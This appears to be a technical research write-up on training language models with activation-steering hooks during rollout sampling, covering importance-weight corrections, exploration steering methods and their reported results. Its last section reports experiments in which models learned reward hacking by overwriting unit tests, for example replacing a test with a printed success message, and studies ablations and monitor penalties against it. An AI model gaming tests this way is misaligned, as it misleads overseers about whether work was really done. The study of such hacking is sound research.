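In the toy example, where the hook cuts hacking from 50% to 5%, the exact weights are 10 for a hack and 0.53 for an honest attempt. Effective sample size measures how much such uneven weights reduce the information in a batch. SWIFT's *Training Inference Mismatch*, a page of documentation for another training framework, defines it as a fraction:

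ESS = 1 / E[ (w / E[w])² ]

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of rollouts, is 1 when all weights are equal. Here the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.53² = 5.26, so the fraction is 1/5.26 = 0.19, or about three rollouts in sixteen.

A cap of 2 lowers the weight on a hack from 10 to 2 and leaves the honest attempts alone. With a mean baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the expected update is

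0.05 × 2 × 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.53 × (−0.04) × (−0.5) = 0.038 + 0.010 = 0.048

This is barely above the uncorrected 0.038 and far below the full correction's 0.20. Other common treatments give quite different results:

| Treatment of the weights | Weight on a hack | Weight on an honest attempt | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard samples with a weight above 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.010 |
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 0.038 |
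| Cap at 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.048 |
| Cap at 2, then rescale to a mean of 1 | 3.33 | 0.88 | 0.080 |
| Cap at 5 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.105 |
| No cap | 10 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Li gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range for token caps, which here gives an update between 0.039 and 0.105. For engine noise, the cap trades bias against variance. With a suppressing hook, it also determines how much of the suppression is trained into the weights.

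Capping the weights also brings back part of the update's dependence on the baseline. The average of ∇log π is −0.45 without weights, zero with exact weights and −0.20 with weights capped at 2. The capped update is therefore 0.20 times the baseline, which is zero without a baseline and 0.12 with a baseline of 0.6.

The cap has no such effect when steering makes a behaviour more common. In the earlier example, where steering raised the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, no weight exceeds 1.11, so a cap of 2 never applies and the correction is exact. Truncated importance sampling therefore preserves most of a hook's suppression of hacking but cancels the extra training signal that steering gives to rare successes. A floor under small weights would keep more of that signal, but when Yu and colleagues raised small weights in runs with ordinary engine noise, accuracy on held-out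 problems fell.

### One weight per token or one per response

The toy response is a single decision, but a real response has thousands of tokens, so the trainer needs a rule for combining their ratios. Token-level correction weights each token's gradient by that token's ratio. Sequence-level correction weights every token's gradient by the product of all the ratios in the response.

The product of the per-token ratios is the exact importance weight, but it is rarely usable on long responses. If the ratios have a geometric mean of 1.02 over 1,000 tokens, the product is about 4 × 10⁸. Most long responses instead get a weight well below 1, and a few get enormous ones, because the tokens are sampled from the hooked policy, which on average gives them more probability than the clean policy does. If each token alone gave an effective sample size of 0.99 per rollout and the tokens were independent,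 a 1,000-token response would have an effective sample size of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, so matching one clean rollout would take about 23,000 hooked rollouts.

Token weights avoid this, but they don't correct for the fact that the earlier tokens also came from the hooked policy. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) make the general point that a per-decision ratio corrects the choice of action in the states the sampler reached, but not how often it reached them.

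Suppose the model chooses between the hack and honest work at one token, and the hook doesn't affect anything after it. The model hacks in 50% of rollouts under the clean policy but only 5% with the hook. Token-level correction therefore gives the token that chooses the hack a weight of 10, but it gives every later token in the hack a weight of 1, even though those tokens also appear in only a tenth as many rollouts. The correction restores the full incentive to choose the hack but only a tenth of the training on how to carry it out.

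*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) bounds the difference between the token-weighted and sequence-weighted gradients of a response. The bound is proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute log-ratios over the response's tokens. For a 1,000-token response with a ratio of 1.02 at every token, D is about 20 and this factor is in the hundreds of millions, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

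Some trainers also discard whole responses whose mismatch looks too large. One of verl's filters computes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, which doesn't grow with length, and typically keeps the response if the mean is between 0.999 and 1.001. In the example with one deciding token among 1,000, a hack has a geometric mean of 10^(1/1000) = 1.0023 and an honest attempt has one of 0.9994, so the filter would discard every hack and keep every honest attempt. A developer who switched it on to remove numerical outliers would strengthen the suppression, perhaps without noticing.

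### How a hook differs from engine noise

Yu and colleagues measured engine noise as a shift in a token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, the median shift was zero at every level of confidence, but the distribution had a heavy tail. Even in this model, a few very large importance ratios made their bound on the error of exact importance weighting more than twenty times the bound without weights.

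The shift a hook causes doesn't centre on zero. In the toy example, it lowers the log-odds of a hack by 2.94 every time the choice arises, and the steering strength determines the size of the shift. Yu and colleagues' correction caps unusually large shifts and caps the ratio more tightly for confident tokens. That suits occasional numerical errors, but a hook's largest shifts may be what the researcher intended.

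The closest published analogue to a permanent hook is in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026), which kept the same random offset on the sampler's weights throughout training. With a 0.6B model on Countdown, training with per-token importance weights capped at 2 was stable under the smallest of three offsets but collapsed at about step 180 and step 40 under the larger two.

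Their explanation refines the covariance formula for long responses. At a given prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far), the expected uncorrected update for the next token is

E_μ[A] E_μ[∇log π] + Cov_μ(A, ∇log π)

where A is the advantage. They call the first term drift. It pulls the trained policy towards the sampler after a promising prefix and away from it after a mistake, whether or not the next token affects the reward. GRPO's group mean makes the average advantage zero over all responses to a prompt, but not at each prefix. The sampler then receives the updated weights with the same offset on top, so the bias can compound.

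A hook that the engine reapplies after every update has the same structure. After promising prefixes, the trained policy learns to imitate the hooked policy, and the engine then applies the hook to the updated policy. A random offset doesn't target a behaviour, so these runs can't show what behaviour the policy would learn from a hook. They suggest that capped importance weights may fail sooner when a permanent edit is stronger.

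A persistent edit also rules out the usual repair for stale weights, which is to copy the current weights to the sampler, because the engine applies the same edit to the new weights. Li, Zhou and Lan trained a 1.7B model while the sampler kept its initial weights. Importance weighting stayed close to on-policy training until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. Their proposed method copies the weights when the fraction crosses that threshold. In the toy example the fraction starts at 0.19, and the researcher would have to weaken the hook to raise it. Weakening the hook enough to cut hacking from 50% to about 15% brings the fraction to one half, though a threshold found with stale weights may not be the right one for hooks.

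### Recording the right denominator

Computing the importance weight requires the probability with which the hooked engine sampled each token. The simplest way to get it is to have the engine store the log-probability when it samples the token, with the hook on. The stored value must also reflect any temperature scaling or filtering of unlikely tokens. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM because their version couldn't return probabilities after these adjustments. Li, Zhou and Lan also pass the sampled token IDs to the trainer rather than the decoded text, since retokenizing the text can produce different tokens.

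A researcher who didn't store the probabilities can run the finished text through the trainer with the hook on. The hook has to act at the same layers and positions as during sampling, because an edit to one token's activations affects the predictions for later tokens. This pass misses the numerical difference between the two programs. If the engine's probabilities are also available, the researcher can separate all three sources of mismatch exactly:

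log(clean now / engine) = log(clean now / clean at sampling) + log(clean at sampling / hooked in trainer) + log(hooked in trainer / engine)

The three terms measure, in order, the optimiser's changes to the weights, the effect of the hook, and the engine noise. Li, Zhou and Lan use the same approach to separate the effect of stale weights from engine noise, and the middle term extends it to a hook.

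Recomputing the denominator with the hook off sets every weight to 1, and ordinary monitoring may not reveal the mistake. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes a GRPO run that recomputed the denominator and so ignored the engine noise. Reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, yet the estimated KL divergence between the current policy and the recomputed one stayed close to that of the matched engine. Reward later fell almost to zero.

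Using the engine's stored probabilities inside the clipped ratio also failed in that setup, and reward again fell to about 0.4. The paper explains that the optimiser improved the trainer's version of the model while the engine's version generated the rollouts. In an early check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage. A hook changes which version matters, because the developer removes it after training and uses the clean policy. An improvement that appears only in the hooked rollouts therefore has no value.

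### Newer corrections

Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the average of ∇log π under the sampler at each prefix. This removes the drift and leaves the covariance under the sampler. In the toy example, the update stays at 0.038 because a mean baseline already removes the drift from a single decision. In a long response, score centering would stop the model from imitating the hook at each prefix, and it would not give rare hacks extra weight, so it suits suppression better than full importance weighting. It needs the hooked engine's probabilities for its most likely tokens at every position. Storing the top 128 was enough in Marek and Ryabinin's runs.

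The evidence comes from experiments with quantization, stale model weights and random offsets, not activation hooks. With a 30B model and the most severely quantized sampler, score centering reached 30% training accuracy and truncated importance sampling reached 12%, while every other method ended below 5%. Score centering did worse when the sampler's choices differed more from the trainer's. In Li, Zhou and Lan's 40-step runs with stale model weights, accuracy was 12.2% with score centering alone and 32.0% with capped importance weights added. A strong activation hook could also make score centering less effective, and adding importance weights would bring back some of the hacking gradient.

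In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address engine noise by adding random noise of a learned size to the activations entering each layer during the update. They use the resulting probabilities as the numerator of the importance ratio. This smooths the policy and makes extreme ratios rarer. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5B model trained this way averaged 37.9%, compared with 36.4% for the best alternative they tested and 35.8% for GRPO.

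The analysis assumes that the sampler's errors average to zero and that the added noise is large enough to mask them without distorting the policy. A steering vector shifts every activation in the same direction, so the error it introduces doesn't average to zero, and noise large enough to mask it might ruin the model. Centering the noise on the steering vector would solve that, but the trainer would then have to run with the hook on and would no longer be training the clean policy.

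In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can make the engine and the trainer choose different subnetworks, called experts, for the same token. Routing replay fixes this mismatch by having the engine record its choice of experts for each token and the trainer reuse it, as Wang (2026) explains in a technical write-up.

Replaying expert choices doesn't remove a hook's effect, and it can carry some of that effect into what the trainer records as the clean policy. An activation edit can change which experts the model chooses. If the trainer replays those choices with the hook off, it passes clean activations through experts that the hooked model selected.

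*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* tries to avoid large weights by treating some sampled tokens as if the current policy had produced them. Let M be the largest importance ratio of any token at a given position. The method accepts a sampled token with ratio w with probability w/M and sets its weight to 1. Otherwise, the token keeps the weight w. The paper reports consistent gains on mathematics and search tasks when training on data from older versions of the policy.

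In the toy example M is 10, so every hack passes and its weight drops from 10 to 1. Honest attempts pass 5% of the time, so their average weight is 0.55. The expected update is 0.029, lower than the 0.038 without any correction. The paper proves that the tokens that pass follow the clean policy's distribution, but its claim of zero bias doesn't hold for the mixture, because the failed tokens no longer follow the sampler's distribution after the test and their old weights are therefore wrong. With a hook, this method would fail to correct for the behaviour that the hook suppresses most.

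### What to log

A developer can monitor the mismatch without correcting for it, and SWIFT has a setting for exactly that. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes the measures that verl records at every step, including the KL divergence and the variance of the token weights. For a hook, the following are the most useful:

| Quantity | Toy value | What it measures |
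|---|---|---|
| KL from hooked to clean policy | 0.49 | Average shift in the log-probability of sampled tokens |
| Variance of the weights | 4.26 | How unevenly an exact correction would count the samples |
| Effective sample size before the cap | 0.19 | Share of the batch's information left after exact weighting |
| Mean weight after the cap | 0.6 | Total weight left after the cap, compared with 1 before it |
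| Share of samples capped | 5% | How often the cap applies, best split by type of behaviour |
| Weighted hacking rate | 50% | Estimate of how often the clean policy hacks |

Capping the weights before computing the effective sample size can make it misleadingly high. In the toy example, it is 0.78 after the cap at 2. The effective sample size can also mislead in small batches. Of the sixteen-rollout groups, 44% contain no hack. Every weight in these groups is 0.53, so the effective sample size is 1, its maximum, though a mean weight so far below 1 is a sign that high-weight rollouts are missing.

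Averages over tokens hide the effect of a hook that acts on only a few decisions. If one token in 1,000 has a KL of 0.5 and the rest have none, the mean KL is only 0.0005, so the log should also include the largest ratios and the totals for whole responses. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds average response length, because it found that a sudden rise in length gives early warning of instability.

The weighted hacking rate uses the exact weights to estimate how often the clean policy hacks, without changing the gradient. Hacks make up 5% of the samples and have a weight of 10, so the estimate is 50%, which matches the clean policy's rate. On long responses, this estimate has the same variance problem as any sequence-level weight, so it's more reliable to generate a small set of rollouts with the hook off at regular intervals and count the hacks directly.

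## Steering the samples to explore more widely

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Policy Rollouts* that when every rollout in a group fails, drawing more samples from the same distribution isn't enough. When they went from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose only from 45.3% to 45.8%.

Steering changes the distribution that rollouts are sampled from. Several methods from 2026 alter the model's computation for some or all of the rollouts in a group, then train the unsteered policy on the resulting text. They differ in what they reward and in whether they correct for the mismatch, and the choice of reward limits the choice of correction.

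### Paying for the strength of the push

*VSPO* steers towards a style. For example, a developer might want a model that answers correctly and explains things the way an expert would. If the model hardly ever writes like that, a reward for expert style has almost no samples to reinforce.

The steering vector comes from the model's own correct answers. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites each answer twice, once for experts and once for beginners. The method keeps 200 pairs in which both versions are still correct and clearly differ in style, and takes the mean difference in activations at the layer where steering works best. It then scales the vector so that a strength of 1 moves the text roughly to one end of the observed range of style scores, which makes 0.3 a moderate strength.

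During training each prompt gets one rollout at each of several strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward is

r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ is the task reward, β is the strength used for that rollout and α is a constant. The bonus αβ depends only on the strength. A rollout sampled at 0.3 that comes out in plain style anyway earns the same bonus as one in perfect expert style.

On average the bonus still favours the right text. Take two outcomes, an expert answer and a plain one, each with probability 0.5 under the clean policy. Suppose steering up makes the expert answer 95% likely and steering down makes it 5% likely, with a bonus of +c for steering up and −c for steering down. Then 95% of the expert answers come from upward steering, and their average bonus is 0.95c − 0.05c = 0.9c. Plain answers average −0.9c. The bonus works as a style score that no second model has to compute.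 Before division by the standard deviation, it adds

0.5 × 0.9c × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.9c) × (−0.5) = 0.45c

to the update of the logit for the expert answer.

This signal exists only because *VSPO* leaves the mismatch uncorrected. If the trainer weighted each rollout by its clean probability divided by its probability at the strength that produced it, the weighted average of ∇log π would be zero at every strength and would stay zero when multiplied by a bonus. Capping the weights at 2 would leave 0.20c.

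A correction that divides the clean probability by the text's average probability over all the strengths would preserve the bonus. In the toy example, that average equals the clean probability, so every weight is 1 and the full 0.45c remains. This correction requires one forward pass per strength for every rollout. *VSPO* reports no run with either correction.

### What the bandit proof requires

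*VSPO* backs the method with a proof about bandits, which are decision problems with a single step and a fixed set of options. Each option has a task reward and a behaviour score, and the target is the option with the highest behaviour score, with ties broken by task reward. GRPO with a direct reward for the behaviour gets within ε of the best expected reward after at most

Δmax / (2η(1 − 1/G)Δmin) × log(C₀/ε)

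steps. Here G is the group size, η the step size, Δmin and Δmax the smallest and largest reward gaps between the target and another option, and C₀ a constant set by the starting policy. For *VSPO* the corresponding number is

λΔmax / (2η√(1 − 1/G) × ((1 − 1/G)Δmin + γ)) × log(C₀/ε)

The constant λ, which is at least 1, loosens the bound. The margin γ tightens it, and measures how much more the positively steered distribution favours the target than any other option. When γ is zero, *VSPO* has the weaker guarantee. Both methods' bounds are upper limits on the number of steps needed, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that training is faster.

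The bigger problem is a second condition, which requires the contrast between the steered distributions to be large compared with the differences in behaviour score. With two options that score 1 and 0, let p₊ and p₋ be the target's probabilities under positive and negative steering. The proof assumes that the clean probability p is their average, and the condition becomes

(p₊ − p₋)² ≥ 4p(1 − p)

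which simplifies to p₊² + p₋² ≥ p₊ + p₋. The square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself, so this holds only if p₊ and p₋ are each exactly 0 or 1. Leaving aside policies that have already settled on one option, positive steering must always produce the target and negative steering never, which puts the clean policy at exactly 50%. Even the toy example's 95% and 5% fall short, with 0.905 on the left and 1 on the right.

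The proof requires the condition to hold at every step, but the first successful update violates it by moving the clean policy above 50%. Adding more options doesn't help, because the one with the lowest behaviour score imposes the same requirement. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any run in which the behaviour scores differ and training makes progress. The guarantee also requires the most extreme contrast possible, while the paper's practical advice is to keep β small and make the change gradually through repeated updates. Support for *VSPO* has to come from its experiments.

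### Results with style vectors

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps. Claude rated the style of its explanations from 0 (elementary) to 100 (expert). With expert style as the goal, the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, were:

| Training method | Expertise score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 44.0% |
| GRPO with a reward for expert style | 30.6 | 63.5% |
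| GRPO with a style instruction during sampling only | 30.5 | 59.2% |
| Supervised training on Claude's rewrites | 45.0 | 66.3% |
| *VSPO* | 64.3 | 75.4% |

Rewarding the style directly barely changed the score, which is consistent with expert-style answers being too rare to reinforce. Claude both wrote the rewrites used to build the vector and judged the results, so its judgments may have favored *VSPO*. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, *VSPO* still scored 73.6, compared with 52.9 for supervised training.

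The third row is the closest comparison, because it also samples from an altered model and trains the unaltered one. For elementary style on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the instruction scored almost as well as the vector (20.1 against 19.9, where lower is better), but its accuracy was lower (76.4% against 84.5%). The paper describes no counterpart to the strength bonus for this baseline, so the bonus may explain as much of the gap as the vector does.

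*VSPO* also trained the model to resist misleading hints in the prompt, a task where answering correctly is itself the desired behaviour. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 64.2%, the highest of the methods compared. When the goal was shorter reasoning on MMLU-Pro, *VSPO* reached 60.8% accuracy with an average of 2,345 tokens, compared with 59.1% and 2,617 tokens for a length penalty.

### Whether steered rollouts are on-policy

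*VSPO* calls its steered rollouts on-policy. They are generated with the current policy's weights, but steering changes the distribution they are sampled from. As evidence that steered text stays likely under the original model, *VSPO* measures the text's negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log(probability) over its tokens, at the largest steering strength used in training.

A low NLL doesn't show that the steered distribution is close to the original one, because the average NLL combines two quantities:

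average NLL under π of samples from μ = entropy of μ + KL(μ‖π)

Steering that makes the samples more alike lowers their entropy, which can hide a large divergence from the clean policy. In the earlier toy example, where the hook cuts hacking from 50% to 5%, the clean policy gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5. The NLL is therefore 0.69 for both clean and hooked samples, even though the KL divergence between the policies is 0.49. Measuring the mismatch requires subtracting the steered policy's entropy from the NLL or logging the importance weights.

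### Directions from the model's own successes

Activation-Space Exploration (ASE), from Zeng and colleagues, steers rollouts toward correct answers and needs no teacher model. When a problem has both correct and incorrect rollouts, ASE pairs them at random and runs the text through the current model without steering. It averages each response's activations at one layer, then subtracts the incorrect response's average from the correct one's. Because both responses answer the same problem, the subtraction cancels much of the problem's content.

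ASE sorts these differences into three clusters and uses the mean of each as a steering direction, because a single average would mix different ways of succeeding. During training, it re-estimates the three directions from new rollouts, matches each to its closest previous direction, and averages the two. Each problem gets eight rollouts, two without steering and two along each direction. The reward is the usual check of the final answer.

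Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks, with steering off and eight answers per question. Average accuracy was 25.47% after GRPO and 30.34% after ASE. The gain was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 48.96% to 50.83%. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model improved from 50.26% to 55.67% on six visual mathematics benchmarks. Steering lengthened each training step by about 1% for the 1.7B model and 7% for the vision-language model.

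For the 1.7B model they also trained with altered directions:

| Directions used while sampling | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 25.47% |
| One random vector, redrawn at each update | 26.65% |
| Three, with correct and incorrect labels shuffled | 27.56% |
| Three random directions | 27.76% |
| Three learned directions, reversed | 27.87% |
| One learned direction | 28.05% |
| Three learned directions (ASE) | 30.34% |

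Steering in random directions achieved 47% of ASE's gain over GRPO, and steering in the reverse of the learned directions achieved 49%. The reversed vectors point away from correct answers, so their benefit is hard to explain if ASE works only by pushing the model towards success. Roughly half of the gain seems to come from varying the rollouts, and the rest from the learned directions.

Some of that first half may have little to do with steering. Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes how GRPO computes advantages and combines the loss, reached 27.73% without steering, about the same as GRPO with random directions. ASE raised accuracy by 1.34 points when added to Dr. GRPO, compared with 4.87 when added to ordinary GRPO, so ASE and Dr. GRPO apparently fix some of the same weaknesses.

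The immediate effect on sampling is also modest. Eight unsteered answers from a frozen vision-language model included at least one correct answer on 54.09% of 954 training problems, and ASE's mixture did so on 56.50%, or 23 more problems. Two answers from different routes included a correct one slightly more often than two from the same route, 40.48% against 38.96%, with equal accuracy per answer. This small advantage could add up over thousands of updates, since each newly solved problem supplies a reward that GRPO would have missed.

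### Noise instead of a direction

Two other methods use random noise in place of a learned direction. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the last hidden layer while a vision-language model processes the prompt. Six of the twelve rollouts in each group get the noise, which fades out over the 60 training steps. A third approach, *Guided-RLVR* (2026), leaves activations unchanged and uses a trained controller to insert guiding tokens into the text.

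Their hook acts after all the layers have run and the model has stored what later tokens will attend to, so it can change only the probabilities of the first generated token. The clean policy generates the rest of the rollout, conditioned on that first token.

At two noise levels, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.0% and 53.5% on five benchmarks outside its training data, compared with 52.0% for GRPO. A second run at the lower of these levels gave a similar gain. But two levels between them gave 52.4% and 50.7%, and the 2.8-point difference between neighbouring settings is larger than the improvement over GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model didn't benefit.

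Jerge and colleagues conclude that independent noise matters and direction doesn't, but their evidence about direction is weaker. They added their learned direction to a variant that drew its noise in opposite pairs and already performed worse than GRPO, averaging 50.1%. The direction left that average unchanged, but they didn't test it with independent noise. It also affected only the first token, whereas ASE steers at every token and benefits clearly from learned directions.

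Liu and colleagues' method, EDEN, adds one extra position between the prompt and the response. This position holds the embedding of a token from the model's vocabulary, called the anchor, plus noise. Four of the sixteen rollouts get this extra input, with the same anchor but different noise, and EDEN removes it for the update. With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 58.90% to 61.34%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 64.87% to 65.48%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, which wider exploration should increase, rose from 74.37% to 78.01%.

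On the 0.5B model, noise without an anchor scored 43.39%, below GRPO's 45.67%, while EDEN scored 47.95%. An anchor without noise gave 45.42%, and a new random anchor for every rollout gave 43.86%. One random anchor kept for the whole run gave 46.37%. The rollouts for a problem did best when they shared a displacement and varied around it. Together with the ASE results, this suggests that unstructured noise is the least reliable way to steer exploration, although it may be enough when it is applied only to the first token.

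### When every answer in the group is wrong

Exploration steering helps with a group of wrong answers only if a steered rollout succeeds. After 2,000 steps, 53% of EDEN's groups still had identical rewards, compared with 58% for GRPO. Both figures include groups in which every answer was correct.

*VSPO* doesn't have this problem, because rollouts at different strengths get different bonuses even if all of them fail. With the five strengths listed earlier and no correct answers, the advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41 regardless of α, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a developer chose a tiny α to keep style secondary, every all-wrong group would still produce full-sized updates that reinforce wrong answers for having the right style. Without the division, a tiny α would keep these updates small.

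Chen and colleagues try to extract a signal from failures. Their paper is about steering vectors, but its RL experiments use the vector only to score wrong answers and don't edit activations during sampling. The unsteered policy generates the rollouts and is also the policy being trained, so the vector creates no off-policy mismatch.

Before training, they average the activations of correct and incorrect rollouts from about 500 samples and take the difference. During training, they project each wrong rollout's activations onto this direction, averaging over the second half of the answer, and standardise the result within the group. This gives a score z. The advantage becomes

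A + 0.1z for a wrong answer, and A for a correct one

When every answer in a group is wrong, A is zero, so the update favours the wrong answers whose activations look most like those of correct answers. The resulting advantages are typically about 0.1 in size, compared with 1.73 for a correct answer when two of eight succeed.

They call this SV-Rescue, and its effect is correspondingly small. On grade-school mathematics with a 1.5B model, GRPO averaged 77.60% over three runs and SV-Rescue averaged 78.13%, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.93. An existing method that assigns advantages in such groups by token entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of each token, reached 78.64%, and combining the two gave 78.87%. None of these differences is clearly larger than the variation between runs. A random direction gave 77.54% in a single run, so there is no sign that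 shifting the advantages of wrong answers helps by itself.

Llama-3.2-3B, which produced the most wrong answers, gained more, from 81.83% to 84.49%. Adding a schedule that raises the sampling temperature after steps with many all-wrong groups brought it to 86.71%. Results on programming tasks were mixed, and Qwen3-4B dropped from 37.19% to 35.18% with SV-Rescue. The paper suggests that code may need a different correctness direction from mathematics.

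### How much the correction matters

The methods handle the mismatch in quite different ways:

| Method | Change during sampling | Reward | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VSPO* | Style vector at strengths up to ±0.3 | Task reward plus αβ | None |
| ASE, by Zeng and colleagues | Three directions, each push of length 0.5 | Task reward | Token weights with a cap |
| EDEN, by Liu and colleagues | Extra input with noise of 12–18% of the anchor's length | Task reward | No weights, but a filter and smaller advantages |
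| Last-layer noise, by Jerge and colleagues | Initial noise of 20–50% of the activation's length | Task reward | None |
| SV-Rescue, by Chen and colleagues | None | Task reward, with a shifted advantage for wrong answers | None needed for steering |

In theory, importance weights could make a large difference. In the earlier example, the clean policy solves the problem once in a thousand attempts and the steered policy once in ten. With groups of eight rollouts and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected push towards the solution is 0.0026 without steering. If all eight rollouts are steered, the push is 0.0023 with exact importance weights and 0.21 without them, about 80 times as strong as without steering.

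ASE corrects with token weights and still improves on GRPO. One likely reason is the same gap in token-level correction that left hacks undertrained in the earlier example, but here it has the opposite effect. If steering makes the model a hundred times as likely to choose a token that commits it to a new approach, that token gets a weight of 0.01, but the tokens that carry out the approach keep their full weight and appear in a hundred times as many rollouts. The model gets much more training in carrying out the new approach without becoming much more likely to start it. Lower gradient noise may also help.

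How far this explains ASE is unknown. Its steering is probably much gentler than in the example, and the published training curves show rewards, accuracy and response length but not the importance weights. None of the main comparisons, including the runs with random and reversed directions, removes the importance weight, so the correction's contribution is unmeasured.

EDEN offers the best evidence that an uncorrected mismatch can do harm. It keeps only the altered rollouts with the largest advantages in the batch, positive or negative, and multiplies those advantages by a constant no greater than 1. When Liu and colleagues used all the altered rollouts in the update, gradients spiked repeatedly and average accuracy on two benchmarks dropped from 47.03% to 45.62%. Altering half of each group instead of a quarter erased the gain over GRPO. The filter can't replace importance weights because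 it selects rollouts by how unusual their reward was, without accounting for how probable their text is under the clean policy.

An exact correction for the last-layer noise would take little computation. Only the first token comes from an altered distribution, so the importance weight of the whole response is the ratio for that one token. Jerge and colleagues say they apply no such correction. A run with it would be an easy way to test whether the uncorrected mismatch was helping.

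### What remains when steering is off

*VSPO*'s expertise score is the clearest sign that training can move a steered behaviour into the weights. *VSPO* applies its steering vector only during training rollouts, yet the trained model scored 64.3 without it, up from 26.3. GRPO with a direct reward for the same style reached 30.6, so the reward alone doesn't explain the change.

ASE's gains also persist with steering off, but they say less about absorption. Zeng and colleagues added steering at test time to three versions of the 1.7B model:

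| Model | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.74% | 18.86% |
| After GRPO | 25.47% | 25.81% |
| After ASE | 30.34% | 30.85% |

Steering at test time adds only 0.12 points to the untrained model and 0.51 points after ASE. The small gain after ASE is therefore weak evidence that the weights have absorbed what the vectors provide, since the vectors gave little direct benefit to begin with. ASE's directions seem to be useful because they lead different rollouts to different solutions, which can then be selected by reward, whereas fixed steering at test time involves no such selection.

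*VSPO*'s vector, by contrast, keeps working as the model learns the style. The same expert vector produced steadily higher expertise scores when applied to checkpoints from successive stages of training. *VSPO* describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the steered examples become more expert as the model does. Because the vector keeps working, the bonus also has no built-in stopping point. In the toy example it contributes c(p₊ − p₋)/2, which stays positive as long as the vector has any effect, even after the clean policy has reached the style the developer wanted. The task reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model can counteract the bonus. Otherwise the developer has to decide when to stop training.

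## Ablating a reward-hacking direction while the model samples

Wu and Tang tried to keep a bad behaviour out of the training data, whereas exploration steering is meant to bring rare good behaviour in. They ablated a shortcut direction while the model generated its rollouts, updated the weights with the ablation off, and measured how often the trained model still hacked. The ablation lowered the hacking rate from 99.9% to 72.3% in one model and from 78.9% to 53.4% in another. Penalties applied through the reward could reduce hacking much more, and Wu and Tang's explanation for the difference is plausible but untested.

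### How the hack emerges

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode programming problems. Both models date from late 2024, before developers routinely used RL with checkable rewards, so any hacking was unlikely to be left over from earlier RL. As before, code that compiled received a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests, which the model could overwrite, added another 3. Each arm of the comparison ran for 200 steps.

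Without any intervention, the models went through three phases. They first rewrote the tests badly. At step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a test function with three assertions, one of which expected the wrong answer, so the program failed its own test and earned a reward of only 0.5. The models then went back to solving the problems honestly for a while. When honest solutions stayed scarce, they returned to a simpler form of hacking. By step 100, Phi-4-mini was replacing the test function with a line that printed a success message, which earned the full 3.5.

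Wu and Tang also capped the reward for correct solutions in some experiments, and concluded that the rebound depends on how scarce honest reward is. Consistent with this, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that adding easier problems to a very similar environment made hacking rarer and delayed it. A sampling hook makes the model less likely to sample the hack but doesn't make the problems easier. Honest reward therefore stays scarce, and any hack that is sampled still earns more reward than most other samples in its group.

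### The interventions

Wu and Tang extracted directions for shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction tracked the hacking rate most closely. During rollout generation, they used hooks in the middle-to-late layers to apply one-sided ablation to the shortcut direction.

In a comparison arm, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator, and flagged rollouts were penalized. The judge's prompt did not describe the test-overwriting trick.

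Two further arms used Wu and Tang's own method, Advantage Modification, which puts the shortcut direction into the reward and leaves the activations alone. Each rollout gets a score s, the dot product of its activations with the direction, averaged over layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. The method then standardises the score within the group:

z = (s − group mean of s) / max(group standard deviation of s, 0.1)

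The floor of 0.1 stops tiny differences from becoming large values of z. Only rollouts that score above the group mean are penalized, in one of two ways:

additive: r′ = r − α max(z, 0)

multiplicative: r′ = r (1 − α S(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

Here r is the original reward, α is the strength of the penalty, and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Wu and Tang apply the penalty before GRPO calculates the advantages from r′, so that the group's mean and standard deviation reflect it. Both main arms used α = 2.

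With z = 1, the additive penalty lowers the reward for a successful hack from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still higher than the 0.5 for an honest program that only compiles. The multiplicative penalty lowers the hack's reward to −1.6.

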